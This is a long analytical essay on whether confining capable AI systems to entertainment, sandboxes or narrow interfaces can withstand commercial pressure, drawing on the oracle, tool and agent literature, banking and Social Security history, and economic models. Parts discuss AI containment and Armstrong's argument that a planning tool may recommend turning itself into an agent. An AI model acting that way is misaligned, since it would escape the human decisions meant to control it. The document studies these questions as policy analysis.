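# Commercial pressure and the restriction of capable AI systems to low-stakes uses

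## What it means to restrict an AI system to certain uses

Several companies sell AI systems that can write software, answer medical questions, draft contracts and make up bedtime stories. One proposal is to allow such systems only where little can go wrong: in entertainment, in closed research settings, or behind an interface that does a single job. A domain restriction is a rule or mechanism that lets people use a system for some purposes, called permitted uses, but not for others, called excluded uses. Under this proposal, the excluded uses would include much of the work that customers pay well for, which is the main reason to doubt that the restriction could last.

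### General-purpose models and how companies sell them

A general-purpose model is a neural network, which consists of billions or trillions of numbers known as weights. A training program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network does well on its training task. Older systems each learned one job, so a chess program could not read an X-ray unless it was trained again. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn from an enormous body of text and acquire a very wide range of skills. The same weights produce both poetry and tax advice, so a developer who wants to permit the poetry and forbid the tax advice has to add the restriction afterwards.

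Customers get these models in three ways. With a chat product, they type into a website or an app, and the model runs on the company's computers. With a programming interface, or API, the model still runs on the company's computers, but the customer's software sends the requests and builds the replies into another product, such as a travel site's help desk. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines.

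In a chat product or an API, every request and reply passes through the seller's computers, so the seller can screen them, refuse some, keep records and close the accounts of customers who break the rules. But the seller sees only text and has to guess at its purpose. A question about how a toxin acts on nerves reads the same whether a student or a poisoner sends it. An API customer may also serve a million people whom the seller never deals with. The publisher of an open-weight model can do far less to monitor or control its use. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the publisher doesn't see the requests, will learn of a breach only by chance and cannot recall the copies. Refusals trained into the model offer little help. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, writes in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering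 the future* that people can remove most safety measures from an open model, and generally do.

### Four kinds of limit

A domain restriction, which is easy to confuse with other limits on AI, lets the same customer use a system for some purposes but not others. For example, a company might let customers retouch holiday photographs with its image model but forbid them to identify strangers with it.

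An access restriction limits who may use a system. A developer restricts access when it offers a model for finding software flaws only to security firms it has vetted, even if those firms can then use it however they like. A capability restriction limits what a system is able to do for anyone. For example, a developer might leave virology papers out of the training data so that the model never learns the subject. Physical containment limits what a system can reach. For example, researchers might run a model on a computer with no network connection and read its answers off a screen.

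In practice, companies combine these restrictions. Under a trusted-access programme, for instance, a company lifts some of its domain restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Undoing a capability restriction requires training the missing skill back in, and undoing containment requires opening a connection. A domain restriction is easier to impose and to lift because it only adds a rule or a filter, leaving the skill, the customer and the connection in place.

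### The instruments

Sellers and governments have half a dozen ways to impose a domain restriction. The simplest is a contract with a particular customer, which the seller can enforce by suing or cutting off supply. Most customers don't negotiate a contract and instead accept a usage policy, a published list of forbidden uses that the company alone writes and can change. Filtering software helps enforce the policy. A smaller program scores each request and reply, then blocks those that look like an excluded use or sends them to a less capable model, known as a fallback. Product design can make the rule unnecessary. For example, a phrasebook app that accepts one sentence and returns its translation has no place to type a request for legal advice.

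Governments control the other two instruments, statutes and export licences. A statute can forbid a use to everyone in a country. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) summarises the European Union's AI Act of 2024 as prohibiting some AI systems, regulating those it classes as high-risk, and applying transparency rules or no rules to the rest, with military AI exempt. An export licence permits a seller to send a product to a foreign buyer, and the government can attach conditions on what the buyer does with it.

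These instruments differ most in who can loosen them. The gatekeeper is the person or body that can relax a restriction or grant exceptions. For a usage policy, a filter or a product design, the gatekeeper is the company selling the system, which also collects the revenue if the restriction is lifted. For a law, it is the legislature, which has no sales to gain and moves slowly. Aguirre counts about three and a half years between the proposal of the AI Act and its entry into force.

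### Oracles, tools and services

The idea of confining a capable AI predates the products. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied the "oracle", an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, as a way to handle a machine far more intelligent than people whose goals might be flawed. It found that even this narrow version presented considerable challenges. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares the oracle with the "genie", which carries out one command and then waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range aims on its own.

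An oracle may answer questions on any subject, including nerve gas, because the proposal restricts only its actions. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, records two of his cautions. People might misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended, and each type of system could more or less emulate the others, so the types do not differ in what they can ultimately do. For example, a person who asks an oracle for a detailed plan and then follows it has most of what a genie would provide. The summary also quotes an older objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argued that question-answering is not so easily separated from goals, because to find a good answer among all possible answers, a system must already be searching hard for something.

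Karnofsky (2012) thought this debate had started from the wrong idea of what an AI system would be. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. His example of a "tool" was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one, and leaves the driver to take it, change the settings or ignore it. In his account, a tool and an "agent" both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then displays the result, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries the action out. The institute imagined an oracle as a confined agent with its own aims, which its keepers had to hold in check, whereas Karnofsky's tool has no aims and so no reason to deceive anyone.

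A tool AI may therefore make any calculation on any subject, but may not act on the result without a human decision. It could plan a corporate takeover or a bombing campaign, provided that people carried out the plan. Karnofsky believed that in nearly all modern software a programmer could separate calculation from execution and have the program display its results instead of acting on them. This is meant as reassurance, but the programmer could just as easily have the program act. Some people had argued to him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of rival teams. He replied that such developers would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. That answer makes safety depend on controlling the people who own the machine rather than on the machine's design. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* quotes a commercial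 objection from the essayist Gwern Branwen, that tools would be less economically valuable than agents.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined the limits of AI systems by task. He proposed that advanced AI would and should take the form of many separate services, each developed and tested for a bounded job. His main example is a translation system, which takes in one text and finishes when it has produced another. Extensive knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering may help it translate better, but training it for quality and efficiency would direct all of that knowledge at the translation. Drexler's model allows services of every kind, including agents with a defined task and services that build other services, but excludes a single general agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals.

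Drexler was describing the industry as well as prescribing a course for it, and he saw the overlap as an advantage because developers adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit the direction of their work. He judged the incentive to build the risky kind of agent "remarkably small", because a full set of services would already supply whatever such an agent could. He and Branwen flatly disagree about which kind of system is more profitable. Drexler did not expect literal confinement to hold, however. Under the heading "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed", he argued that many groups will be able to build comparable systems, so there will always be more capability outside any box than in it.

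The industry has since departed from Drexler's picture in one respect, by adapting large general models, called foundation models, to many jobs. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later reassessment by a reader who still accepts much of Drexler's report, faults it for neglecting these models. The reassessment says Drexler gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. A translation service today may well be a general model with a translation product built on top, whether or not such narrow work needs general skill. In that case, the limits of the service are set in the product rather than the model.

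### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre makes the fullest current proposal. He describes the danger as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He is least worried about systems with only one of these properties, such as a bidding program for auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) or the Go-playing program AlphaGo (highly capable). He would allow systems with two, such as a powerful general model that only responds when asked, under heavier supervision. He would not allow systems with all three, at least until somebody can guarantee their safety.

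Little of this depends on how people use the system. Aguirre wants governments to cap the computation behind any AI output, initially at 10²⁷ arithmetical operations in total and 10²⁰ per second. This is a restriction on capability, and governments would enforce it largely through the few companies that make the specialised chips. He would also make those who build or run a system with all three properties strictly liable, so that they pay for harm even if nobody can prove fault. Systems that lack one of the three would get a "safe harbor" of ordinary liability. Within those limits he wants AI tools in medicine, scientific research and national security, none of which is a low-stakes field. He answers "a clear...maybe" to the question of whether society can manage such tools.

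The proposal was still being made in 2026. *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from May about Aguirre's newer essays, presented a version based on purpose-built tools, human control, liability and limits on access. The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from March, says people should keep both the authority and the capacity to override AI systems. Economists sceptical of growth have reached a similar preference for a different reason. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) favours specialised tools over autonomous systems mainly because, it argues, tools extend human agency while agents replace it.

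### Three confinements

These writers all propose limits on how a system acts, how its makers divide it up, or how powerful it may become. Restricting AI to low-stakes uses is a different and in some ways simpler idea. The capable system already exists, and the restriction limits when people may use it. This kind of restriction has three main versions.

A system restricted to entertainment writes stories, plays characters or runs games. A research sandbox is a closed environment where scientists or engineers can experiment with a system without its outputs reaching live equipment, real customers or the open internet. A narrow interface, such as Drexler's translator, accepts one kind of input and returns one kind of output, even if the model behind it could do more.

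A use looks low-stakes when its worst likely error is small, when someone can notice and reverse the error, and when a person stands between the output and any effect on the world. A bad plot twist, a failed experiment on simulated data and a clumsy sentence in a translated menu all easily meet these conditions. But these judgements concern a single use, and they can change with scale or with what happens next. Aguirre expects companies to produce addictive content tailored to be "compulsively consumed by a single person", and Drexler lists seductive and addictive applications among the risks of AI services, so entertainment for hundreds of millions of people may not be harmless even if no single story hurts anyone. A scientist who designs a molecule in a sandbox can write it in a notebook and take it outside. A system that translates menus will also translate a weapons manual, unless someone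 has trained a filter to tell them apart.

Even if the boundary is sound and a company keeps to it, the company's model would still be capable of legal drafting, software engineering and diagnosis. The only thing keeping it out of those markets may be a policy, a filter or a menu that the company can change at any time. Aguirre estimates the value of automating human labour at a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion in annual output. He also warns that developers who have built a system at great expense will face enormous pressure to deploy it, so he would rather stop the most dangerous systems before anyone builds them. Can a restriction to low-stakes uses survive when the excluded uses are worth that much? Where restrictions on other valuable technologies have survived, what kept them in place?

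## When loosening a restriction counts as erosion

Loosening a restriction does not always mean that it has failed. Suppose a company forbids customers to use its model for calculating drug doses, because the model makes mistakes that could kill a patient. A year later the company drops the ban. The edit to the usage policy would look the same whether or not the company had a good reason. It had one if the new version of the model makes fewer mistakes than a hospital pharmacist, but not if the model is as unreliable as before and a chain of hospitals has offered a large contract.

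Erosion means weakening a restriction while the reason for it still stands. Justified relaxation means loosening a restriction because the danger has fallen or protection against it has improved. Leakage is excluded use that happens while the written rule stays the same, for instance when nurses get doses from the model by presenting their questions as homework problems. Planned expiry means ending a restriction on a date, or on a condition, that its makers announced when they imposed it.

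### Danger, protection and cost

Loosening a restriction is justified if, since the rule took effect, the danger has fallen, protection has improved, or evidence has shown that the danger was smaller than the rule's makers believed. It counts as erosion if the only change is that people have now lost sales, annoyed customers or lost an advantage to rivals because of the rule.

Erosion in this sense is not always a mistake. A government may decide, perhaps correctly, that a rule's drawbacks outweigh the harm it prevents. But the danger remains after the rule is loosened, and an honest government would acknowledge that when explaining its decision.

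In the drug-dose case, good evidence would be error rates from before and after the change, measured on the kind of patients the model will now be used for, or a new safeguard that outsiders can try to break. It helps if the company stated in advance what error rate would end the ban. A clean record under the ban is much weaker evidence, because the ban may be why nobody was harmed.

The company's own claim that its model has become safe is weak evidence, because it would probably say the same thing if it merely wanted the contract. It could do so without lying, since it chooses which tests to run and when to stop testing, and people find it easy to believe what profits them. Its data may still be the best available, so someone else should judge them. The same caution applies to claims from a rival that profits from keeping the restriction.

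### How restrictions weaken

The least noticeable way to loosen a restriction is to reinterpret one of its words. European data-protection law lets organisations reuse personal data only for purposes compatible with the one they collected it for, but Arif Kornweitz notes in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that it is not always clear which purposes are incompatible. An organisation that reads "compatible" broadly can put the data to new uses without any change in the law. A gatekeeper can also raise a numerical threshold, as the US government repeatedly did with the computing speed above which exporters needed a licence. It can also add exceptions. In Kornweitz's account, the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override the same European rule on grounds of national security.

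A restriction can erode while its written terms stay the same. Breaches that the gatekeeper hasn't noticed are a failure of enforcement, but once it knows about them and does nothing, the restriction has eroded. A court can also strike down a restriction by finding that the gatekeeper had no power to impose it. Repeal is the most visible way to loosen a restriction and often the last, since by then little of the restriction may still be in force.

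How a restriction was loosened does not settle whether loosening it was justified. A higher threshold may be a concession, or it may keep an old rule at its original strength after prices or technology have changed. Anthropic's loosening of the safeguards on its Claude Fable model, for example, has to be judged on the same questions about danger and protection as a change in banking law.

### Banks and securities in the United States

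The history of the separation between commercial and investment banking includes nearly all of these routes. A commercial bank takes deposits and makes loans. An investment bank underwrites securities, meaning it buys new bonds or shares from the issuer and resells them to investors. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress separated the two businesses through provisions of the Banking Act of 1933 known as the Glass-Steagall Act. In *Glass-Steagall Act Modernization?*, a briefing for Congress, Jackson (1996) gives the purposes as maintaining the integrity of the banking system, preventing self-dealing and other abuses, and limiting speculation in shares.

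The separation was never complete. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the law barred member banks of the Federal Reserve System from underwriting most securities, with government bonds the main exception. But Section 20 of the act allowed a bank's affiliates (other companies under the same ownership) to underwrite the forbidden securities as long as they were not "engaged principally" in doing so.

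In January 1987 Citicorp and other banking groups were waiting for their supervisor, the Federal Reserve Board, to approve affiliates of this kind. Senator William Proxmire (1987) wrote to the Board's chairman, Paul Volcker, that the Board had no authority to approve them, but it did so anyway. Nine years later, the Board explained its reasoning in *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996). "Principal" could mean "largest", which would have let an affiliate earn up to half its revenue from forbidden securities, or something closer to "substantial". The Board chose the stricter meaning and decided that the activity would not be substantial if it brought in no more than 5 to 10% of an affiliate's gross revenue. It set the first limit at 5%.

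The securities industry sued and mostly lost. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the approvals in *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System*, although Judge Cardamone acknowledged that they let the two kinds of bank compete in a narrow market and "to that extent dismantle the wall of separation". The court also struck down a second limit, which had capped each affiliate at 5% of the national market in any one security. The judges reasoned that Congress had worried about the solvency of banks, which a cap on market share did not protect.

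In 1989 the Board raised the revenue limit to 10% and allowed some affiliates to deal in all kinds of bonds and shares. In 1993 it offered a version of the limit adjusted for interest rates. Changes in rates had cut the income from government bonds, which raised the proportion of revenue that counted toward the limit even at firms whose mix of business had not changed. Only five of the 41 affiliates were using that version in 1996, because the systems it required were expensive. That December the Board raised the limit to 25%, effective March 1997.

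There is some reason to suspect that the regulators simply gave way to the banks. Banks generally supported the 1996 proposal in public comments, while securities firms generally opposed it. The wording of the statute had not changed since 1987, when the Board set the limit of "substantial" at 10%. The Securities Industry Association warned that banks would get by regulation much of what they would otherwise have to seek from Congress. The Board listed lower prices, greater efficiency and stronger competition at home and abroad among the public benefits of the change, but these are drawbacks of the old rule rather than evidence that the danger had shrunk. FindLaw's *Removal of Three Section 20 Firewalls Enhances Opportunities for One-stop Shopping* describes 28 "firewalls" that the Board had originally put between banks and their affiliates, including limits on shared directors and on loans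 to an affiliate's customers. The Board loosened these protections at about the same time as it raised the limit.

The other reading is that the rule had lost much of its purpose, or at least that the 10% limit no longer measured what the Board had intended. Competition had driven down affiliates' commissions on ordinary share dealing. The Board said they fell from between 0.7 and 0.9% of the value of a trade in the early 1980s to below 0.4% in 1995. An affiliate that earned $10 million from forbidden securities and $90 million from commissions would be exactly at the 10% limit. If commission rates halved and its customers traded as much as before, the forbidden share would rise to 18%. If it also moved into corporate bonds, which pay higher fees, and earned $15 million instead of $10 million for the same amount of underwriting, the share would reach 25%. None of the opponents disputed the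 Board's account of these trends. But part of the fall in commissions came before 1987, and many affiliates earned little from commissions anyway.

The Board also refused several banks' requests for a 49% limit, which suggests it was not simply giving in to the industry. New York's banking regulator had arrived at 25% in 1986, when it interpreted the same two words in a state law.

The Board also had evidence about the danger itself. It reported that banking groups had managed the risks of investment banking for nine years. But the affiliates had operated under a 5 or 10% limit and behind the firewalls, so their record could not show what would happen with more business and fewer barriers. Research on the years before 1933 does not have this weakness. In a footnote, the Board cited the economists Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan, who found that securities underwritten by bank affiliates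 in the 1920s performed better than comparable ones from independent firms. It also cited George Benston, who found no support for the belief that securities business had made banks fail. If they were right, Congress acted in 1933 on a mistaken view of the danger.

The Board could make little use of this, because it held that Congress had already decided that the risk became too great once underwriting was an affiliate's principal activity. Even proof that the risk was minimal would not have allowed the Board to raise the limit to 100%. The best argument for relaxing the limit was therefore one for Congress to consider.

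In 1996, critics warned that a 25% limit would let banks combine with the country's largest investment banks, and the Board answered that those firms did not appear to meet it. In April 1998, thirteen months after the new limit took effect, Citicorp announced a merger with Travelers, an insurance group that owned Salomon Smith Barney, one of the largest investment banks. A separate law barred the merged company, Citigroup, from keeping its insurance underwriting business, but gave it two years to sell, with possible extensions. Unless Congress changed the law, one of the world's biggest financial companies would have to break itself up. In November 1999, Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which repealed section 20 and allowed banks, securities firms and insurers to combine.

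The 1993 adjustment was not erosion, since it held the rule at its existing strength. The 1996 increase looks partly like erosion. Market changes explain some of it, but the Board had no evidence of how affiliates would behave at 25%, and it was removing protections at the same time. The repeal is harder to judge, because its timing owed much to the cost of the rule, yet the research on the 1920s gave Congress a respectable reason to act. The 2008 financial crisis did not settle the matter. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed although neither was part of a commercial banking group, while Citigroup, which combined commercial and investment banking, needed a federal rescue.

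### A card marked "not for identification"

People often cite the US Social Security number as an example of a broken promise about use. The government created it in 1936 solely to track workers' earnings, according to the Social Security Administration's history *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009). From 1946 the card carried the words "For Social Security Purposes Not For Identification", as the agency's *Version History* of the card shows. Americans now need the number to pay taxes or open a bank account.

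However, the words on the card did not forbid anyone to use the number. The Congressional Research Service (2005) explains them as a warning that people could get a card without proving who they were. The warning was sensible, since people did use numbers that weren't theirs. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer put a sample card in its wallets with the real number of an executive's secretary, and by 1943, 5,755 people were using her number as their own. Also in 1943, three years before the warning first appeared, President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use Social Security numbers in any new system of permanent account numbers for individuals. An agency can file someone's records under a number without accepting the card as proof of the holder's identity.

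In November 1971, the agency started asking for evidence of identity, but only from new applicants aged 55 or over. It dropped the warning from the card in January 1972 and did not ask all applicants for evidence until 1978. Protection was improving, but the agency removed the warning before most of the improvement had happened, and millions of older cards remained valid.

Use of the Social Security number itself was hardly restricted until 1974, so there was little to erode. Federal agencies made little use of the number in the 1940s and 1950s because they had no reason to change their filing systems until computers arrived. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Number*, the first real limit came in the Privacy Act of 1974, which forbade government agencies to deny people a right or benefit for refusing to disclose their number. The act exempted any disclosure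 that a federal statute required, and Congress later required disclosure for food stamps, school lunches, student loans and blood donation. The service concluded that the exceptions left only minimal restrictions on government use.

The case of the Social Security number is easier to judge than that of the banks. The danger grew as the exceptions multiplied, because the more uses the number had, the more it was worth stealing. By the 2000s the Federal Trade Commission was estimating as many as 9 million identity thefts a year. In 2008 President Bush made agencies' use of the number optional, but by then they had built their systems around it. The agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, estimated in 2006 that removing the numbers from its cards would cost over $300 million. By 2012 its estimate was as high as $845 million.

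### Function creep

Surveillance researchers call this kind of growth function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) found that hundreds of publications a year used the term and that nobody had analysed it. Bert-Jaap Koops, a legal scholar, defines it as a change in the proper activity of a data-processing system that transforms the system imperceptibly and is therefore open to challenge. Koops argues that it differs from ordinary innovation because the change is one of kind, but people do not acknowledge it as such and so never have the debate it calls for. Each new use of the Social Security number looked like one more filing system, but together they produced a national identifier, which a government report had advised against in 1973.

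Function creep and erosion overlap but are not the same. A system can creep into new uses that no rule ever forbade, as the number did before 1974, and a restriction can erode openly, after a public debate and a vote. Koops's point about small steps still matters for judging erosion, because the comparison has to start from the original rule rather than the latest version of it. An increase from 10 to 25% may look like an adjustment, but the whole change from the 5% limit of 1987 to the Citigroup merger is much harder to describe that way.

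Koops's remedy is to review a system regularly and make its operators argue openly that any change fits its purpose. Kornweitz thinks this treats creep as an exception when it is the normal condition of algorithmic systems, which developers build to be repurposed. Face recognition, for example, can control entry to a building one year and track attendance the next. This objection is even stronger for a general-purpose AI model, which has no single proper activity to depart from. The only firm starting point for such a model is a restriction written down with its reason. If the company never recorded why it excluded a use, nobody can later show that the reason no longer applies.

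### Restrictions announced as temporary

The Federal Reserve Board's first limit on bank affiliates was provisional. The Board had found that anything up to 5 or 10% would comply with the law, and it began at 5% to gain experience of supervising the affiliates. The move to 10% in 1989 was therefore close to a planned expiry. But the Board had less basis for its decision that year to let some affiliates deal in corporate bonds and shares. Its two years of experience were with commercial paper (short-term company debt), mortgage-backed securities and a few similar products, so the Board had learned little about the risks of dealing in shares.

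Whether lifting a restriction counts as erosion also depends on how the restriction was set to end. Suppose an AI company bans its model from giving legal advice for six months. After six months, it can lift the ban without breaking its word, even if the model is no safer. If it had instead banned legal advice until outside lawyers had tested the model, lifting the ban without those tests would be erosion, even though everyone had expected the ban to end some day. A company that sets no end, and explains a year later that the ban was a temporary precaution, cannot claim a planned expiry. It has to show that the danger has fallen or that protection has improved, like anyone else who loosens a rule.

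## The argument that commercial pressure defeats use restrictions

Anyone who expects a restriction on AI to go the way of the Glass-Steagall Act needs a reason to think that the AI industry will behave like banking. The usual reason is money. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Permitted and excluded uses draw on the same underlying skill, so nobody can remove one without harming the other.
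2. The excluded uses are worth much more than obeying the restriction.
3. If one supplier turns a customer away, a rival will sell that customer the same thing.
4. Breaches are hard to see or cheap to commit.
5. The gatekeeper gains from relaxing the rule, or comes under pressure from people who would gain.

The conclusion is that the restriction will weaken, through erosion or leakage, while the reason for it still stands.

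Suppose a company lets customers use its model only to write stories and games. A model that can keep the plot of a courtroom drama consistent can probably draft a contract too, and law firms would pay more for that than novelists would pay for help with plots. If the company turns the law firms away, a competitor will sell to them. A lawyer who keeps using the restricted model can ask for a scene in which two characters sign a lease, with the lease included in full, and the filter may not detect it. The company can also remove the restriction whenever sales are poor, because it wrote the rule.

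The premises are not independent. A large value gap (the extra profit or benefit that the excluded uses would bring) attracts rival suppliers, pays for hiding breaches and funds campaigns to change the rule. If the gap is small, the other four premises hardly matter, because few people would bother to break the rule.

### History as a test

If the five premises together guarantee the conclusion, at least one of them must be false for any restriction that lasted. Governments have limited the use of nuclear materials and prescription medicines for decades, so a defender of the argument has to show which premise was false in those cases, for example because there was no rival supplier or no easy way to hide a breach. If all five premises were true in either case, the argument is wrong.

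A restriction that failed is weaker evidence for the argument, because restrictions can weaken even when one of the argument's premises is false. Congress exempted one use of Social Security numbers after another from the 1974 limits, although only one agency issued the numbers and rival supply therefore played no part. A long list of failures would not show that the argument's five conditions caused them.

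The argument also lacks a timetable, so a defender could say of any surviving restriction that it will fail later. To be testable, the conclusion must be that the restriction will weaken within a period that matters, such as before anyone has found a way to make the excluded use safe. The Glass-Steagall Act stood for 54 years before the Federal Reserve Board approved the first securities affiliates. A restriction on AI that held that long would be a success by almost any standard.

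Evidence on most of the premises has to come from particular cases. For shared capability, the cases are attempts to remove skills from models; for rival supply, export controls; for hidden breaches, licence terms; and for the gatekeeper's motives, companies' rules on military and medical work. Economists have tried to estimate the value gap directly.

### How much the excluded uses are worth

Sytsma (2025) compared two hypothetical economies in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI systems can also do whole jobs by themselves, at least as well as people, and can multiply.

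The difference comes down to who counts as a worker. In Tool World, output (Y) depends on capital such as machines and buildings (K), the level of technology (A) and the number of human workers (H):

Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

In Agent World, a number of AI agents (N) join the workforce, and each does the work of ω people:

Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1−α)

Sytsma set α, the share of output that goes to capital, at 0.35, and let ω vary from 1 to 10. Technology improves through research, where tools also make each human researcher more productive, while agents are additional researchers. The human workforce grows by less than 1% a year, which limits growth in Tool World. The number of agents grows with spending on computers and, from some year between 2026 and 2030, can grow faster as computing gets cheaper.

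Because many of these quantities are uncertain, Sytsma simulated both economies from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, each time with a different combination of plausible values. On average, output grew by 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was 2.6 points. By 2045, Agent World's output was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's.

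That last figure exaggerates the typical result. Two economies that start out equal and grow at 5.8% and 2.0% differ by a factor of only about 2.1 after twenty years. At the median growth rates, 4.6% and 2.0%, the factor is about 1.65. The average factor is much higher because growth explodes in a minority of the simulations. Tool World came out slightly ahead in about 2% of all simulations.

Several assumptions also widen the gap. Sytsma assumed that someone has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want, so that agents never cause a disaster. He also assumed that agents can replace people perfectly and that the economy adjusts without mass unemployment or political backlash. He presented the result as an upper bound on the possible gains, and noted that studies of current AI find it complements human labour more than it replaces it. He had no direct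 evidence for the quantity that mattered most, the number of agents that a given amount of computing can support, and let it vary by a factor of a thousand. He also assumed small gains from tools, which by 2045 make the economy only 3% larger than it would be without AI. The gap would be smaller if tools did more, as Drexler expected.

Tool World is also much less restrictive than a rule confining AI to low-stakes uses. A doctor in Tool World can use AI to diagnose a patient, as long as the doctor makes the decision. Confining AI to games and stories would give up the value of agents and much of the value of tools, so the value gap would be larger than Sytsma's. But an AI company captures only part of any gain in national output. If AI makes contracts cheaper, much of the benefit goes to people who need contracts, and the AI company collects only its fee. The pressure on a gatekeeper depends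 on who would gain and how well they can organise, which a growth model leaves out.

Sytsma also calculated that Tool World would need to provide safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's output to justify the cost of the restriction. The lower figure is for a society that strongly dislikes risk. He calls this threshold relatively modest, given that the benefit might be avoiding a catastrophe. But it covers only losses up to 2045. If the difference in growth continued afterwards, the range would be 2.4 to 7.7.

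The restriction can therefore be worthwhile for society even if the excluded uses are worth trillions of dollars. But companies can charge for agents and not for averting a catastrophe. In the median simulation, making it possible for agents to start multiplying one year earlier was worth about 60% of a year's output.

Another result is that economies in which agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce grew only slightly faster than Tool World. Where agents made up at least 90%, annual growth was more than 30 percentage points higher than in Tool World by 2045. If that is even roughly right, allowing a few exceptions to a ban on agents would bring in little money, and most of it would come from abandoning the ban altogether.

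### Tools and agents

Sytsma assumes in his model that agents are better than tools. The best-known argument for this assumption is in Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argues that agents are faster and cheaper, because a tool's owner has to pay a person to read its advice and act on it, and has to wait while they do. Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent. Choosing which data to study or which calculation to run next is a kind of action, so a system that learns to choose actions well should also get better at solving problems.

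Branwen later pointed to what people did with GPT-3, a text-prediction model, after OpenAI offered access to it in June 2020. Within weeks, somebody connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it work by itself. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 study of oracles, offered a variant in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose someone asks a powerful planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources they have. The tool is one of those resources, so for almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn it into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan could also do this less explicitly by recommending that the owner consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice, which has nearly the same effect.

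A commenter objected that Google Maps, when asked for directions to one town, does not give directions to another, and that a tool told to complete a limited task and stop should do so. Armstrong answered that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still be to build an agent. His argument requires a tool that searches over very broad plans and can represent itself as a resource, which a route finder does not do. But a human consultant could also recommend building an agent. If a delivery company asks how to cut its costs, the answer may well be to let its scheduling software book lorries without waiting for a manager.

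The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagreed that tools and agents compete. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he described a large language model as supplying most of the intelligence for whatever someone builds on it. Nearly all the computation goes into training the model to predict text, which involves no action in the world. Developers then add a light layer of further training or instructions to make it a chatbot or an agent. When a reader raised Branwen's essay, Barak replied that the two kinds of system specialise. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation went into the predictor, and argued that learning from actions and rewards would be far too slow to produce the same intelligence.

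Developers have since put much more computation into training by trial and error, so the 99.9% is out of date. Even in 2023, Barak's reply did little to support restricting AI to tools. He accepted that people would build useful agents, and said he was not claiming that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. His account also makes such a restriction look fragile. If only a light layer separates the tool from the agent, the two share nearly all their capability, and a company or customer can easily turn the tool into an agent.

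### Two companies and one rule

A company may obey a rule if the penalty for breaking it is larger than the gain, but competition changes that calculation. Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a year by selling AI for entertainment, and a rule forbids both of them to sell legal advice. If one company breaks the rule alone, it earns $4 million a year from legal advice and takes another $3 million from its rival, because some customers prefer to buy everything from one supplier. If both break the rule, they split the legal market and gain $2 million each. Either way, a company that breaks the rule faces an expected penalty of $4.5 million a year, for instance a 10% chance of a $45 million fine.

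One company's earnings then depend on both companies' choices:

| | Rival obeys | Rival breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company obeys | 10 | 7 |
| Company breaks the rule | 12.5 | 7.5 |

Each company earns more by breaking the rule, whatever its rival does. If the rival obeys, breaking the rule brings in 12.5 instead of 10. If the rival breaks the rule, breaking it too brings in 7.5 instead of 7. Both companies therefore break it and end up with 7.5 each, though they would have had 10 each if both had obeyed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

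A single supplier facing the same gain of 4 and the same penalty would obey. Breaking the rule would leave it with 9.5 instead of 10, because it has no rival to take business from or lose business to. The legal market is worth no more with two companies than with one, but each company now has to worry about losing business to the other.

Obeying the rule is the better choice whatever the rival does only if the expected penalty exceeds 7, the amount a company gains by breaking the rule while its rival obeys. A regulator could achieve this by raising the fine from 45 to more than 70, or by raising the chance of detection from 10% to 16%. If the expected penalty is between 5 and 7, one company breaks the rule and the other does better by obeying it.

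The penalty also has to apply to both companies. Suppose it is 8 for the home company and nothing for its foreign rival. The foreign company will sell legal advice, and the home company will obey the rule and lose 3 a year to its rival. The home company will probably complain to the government that the rule helps foreign companies without protecting anyone.

On the same figures, each company would end up with 10 under strict enforcement, 7.5 under weak enforcement, and 12 with no rule, since both could then sell legal advice without a penalty. They would therefore lobby for repeal if it were possible, and otherwise for strict enforcement over weak. A company can be sincere in calling for tougher rules and may still support abolishing them when that becomes possible.

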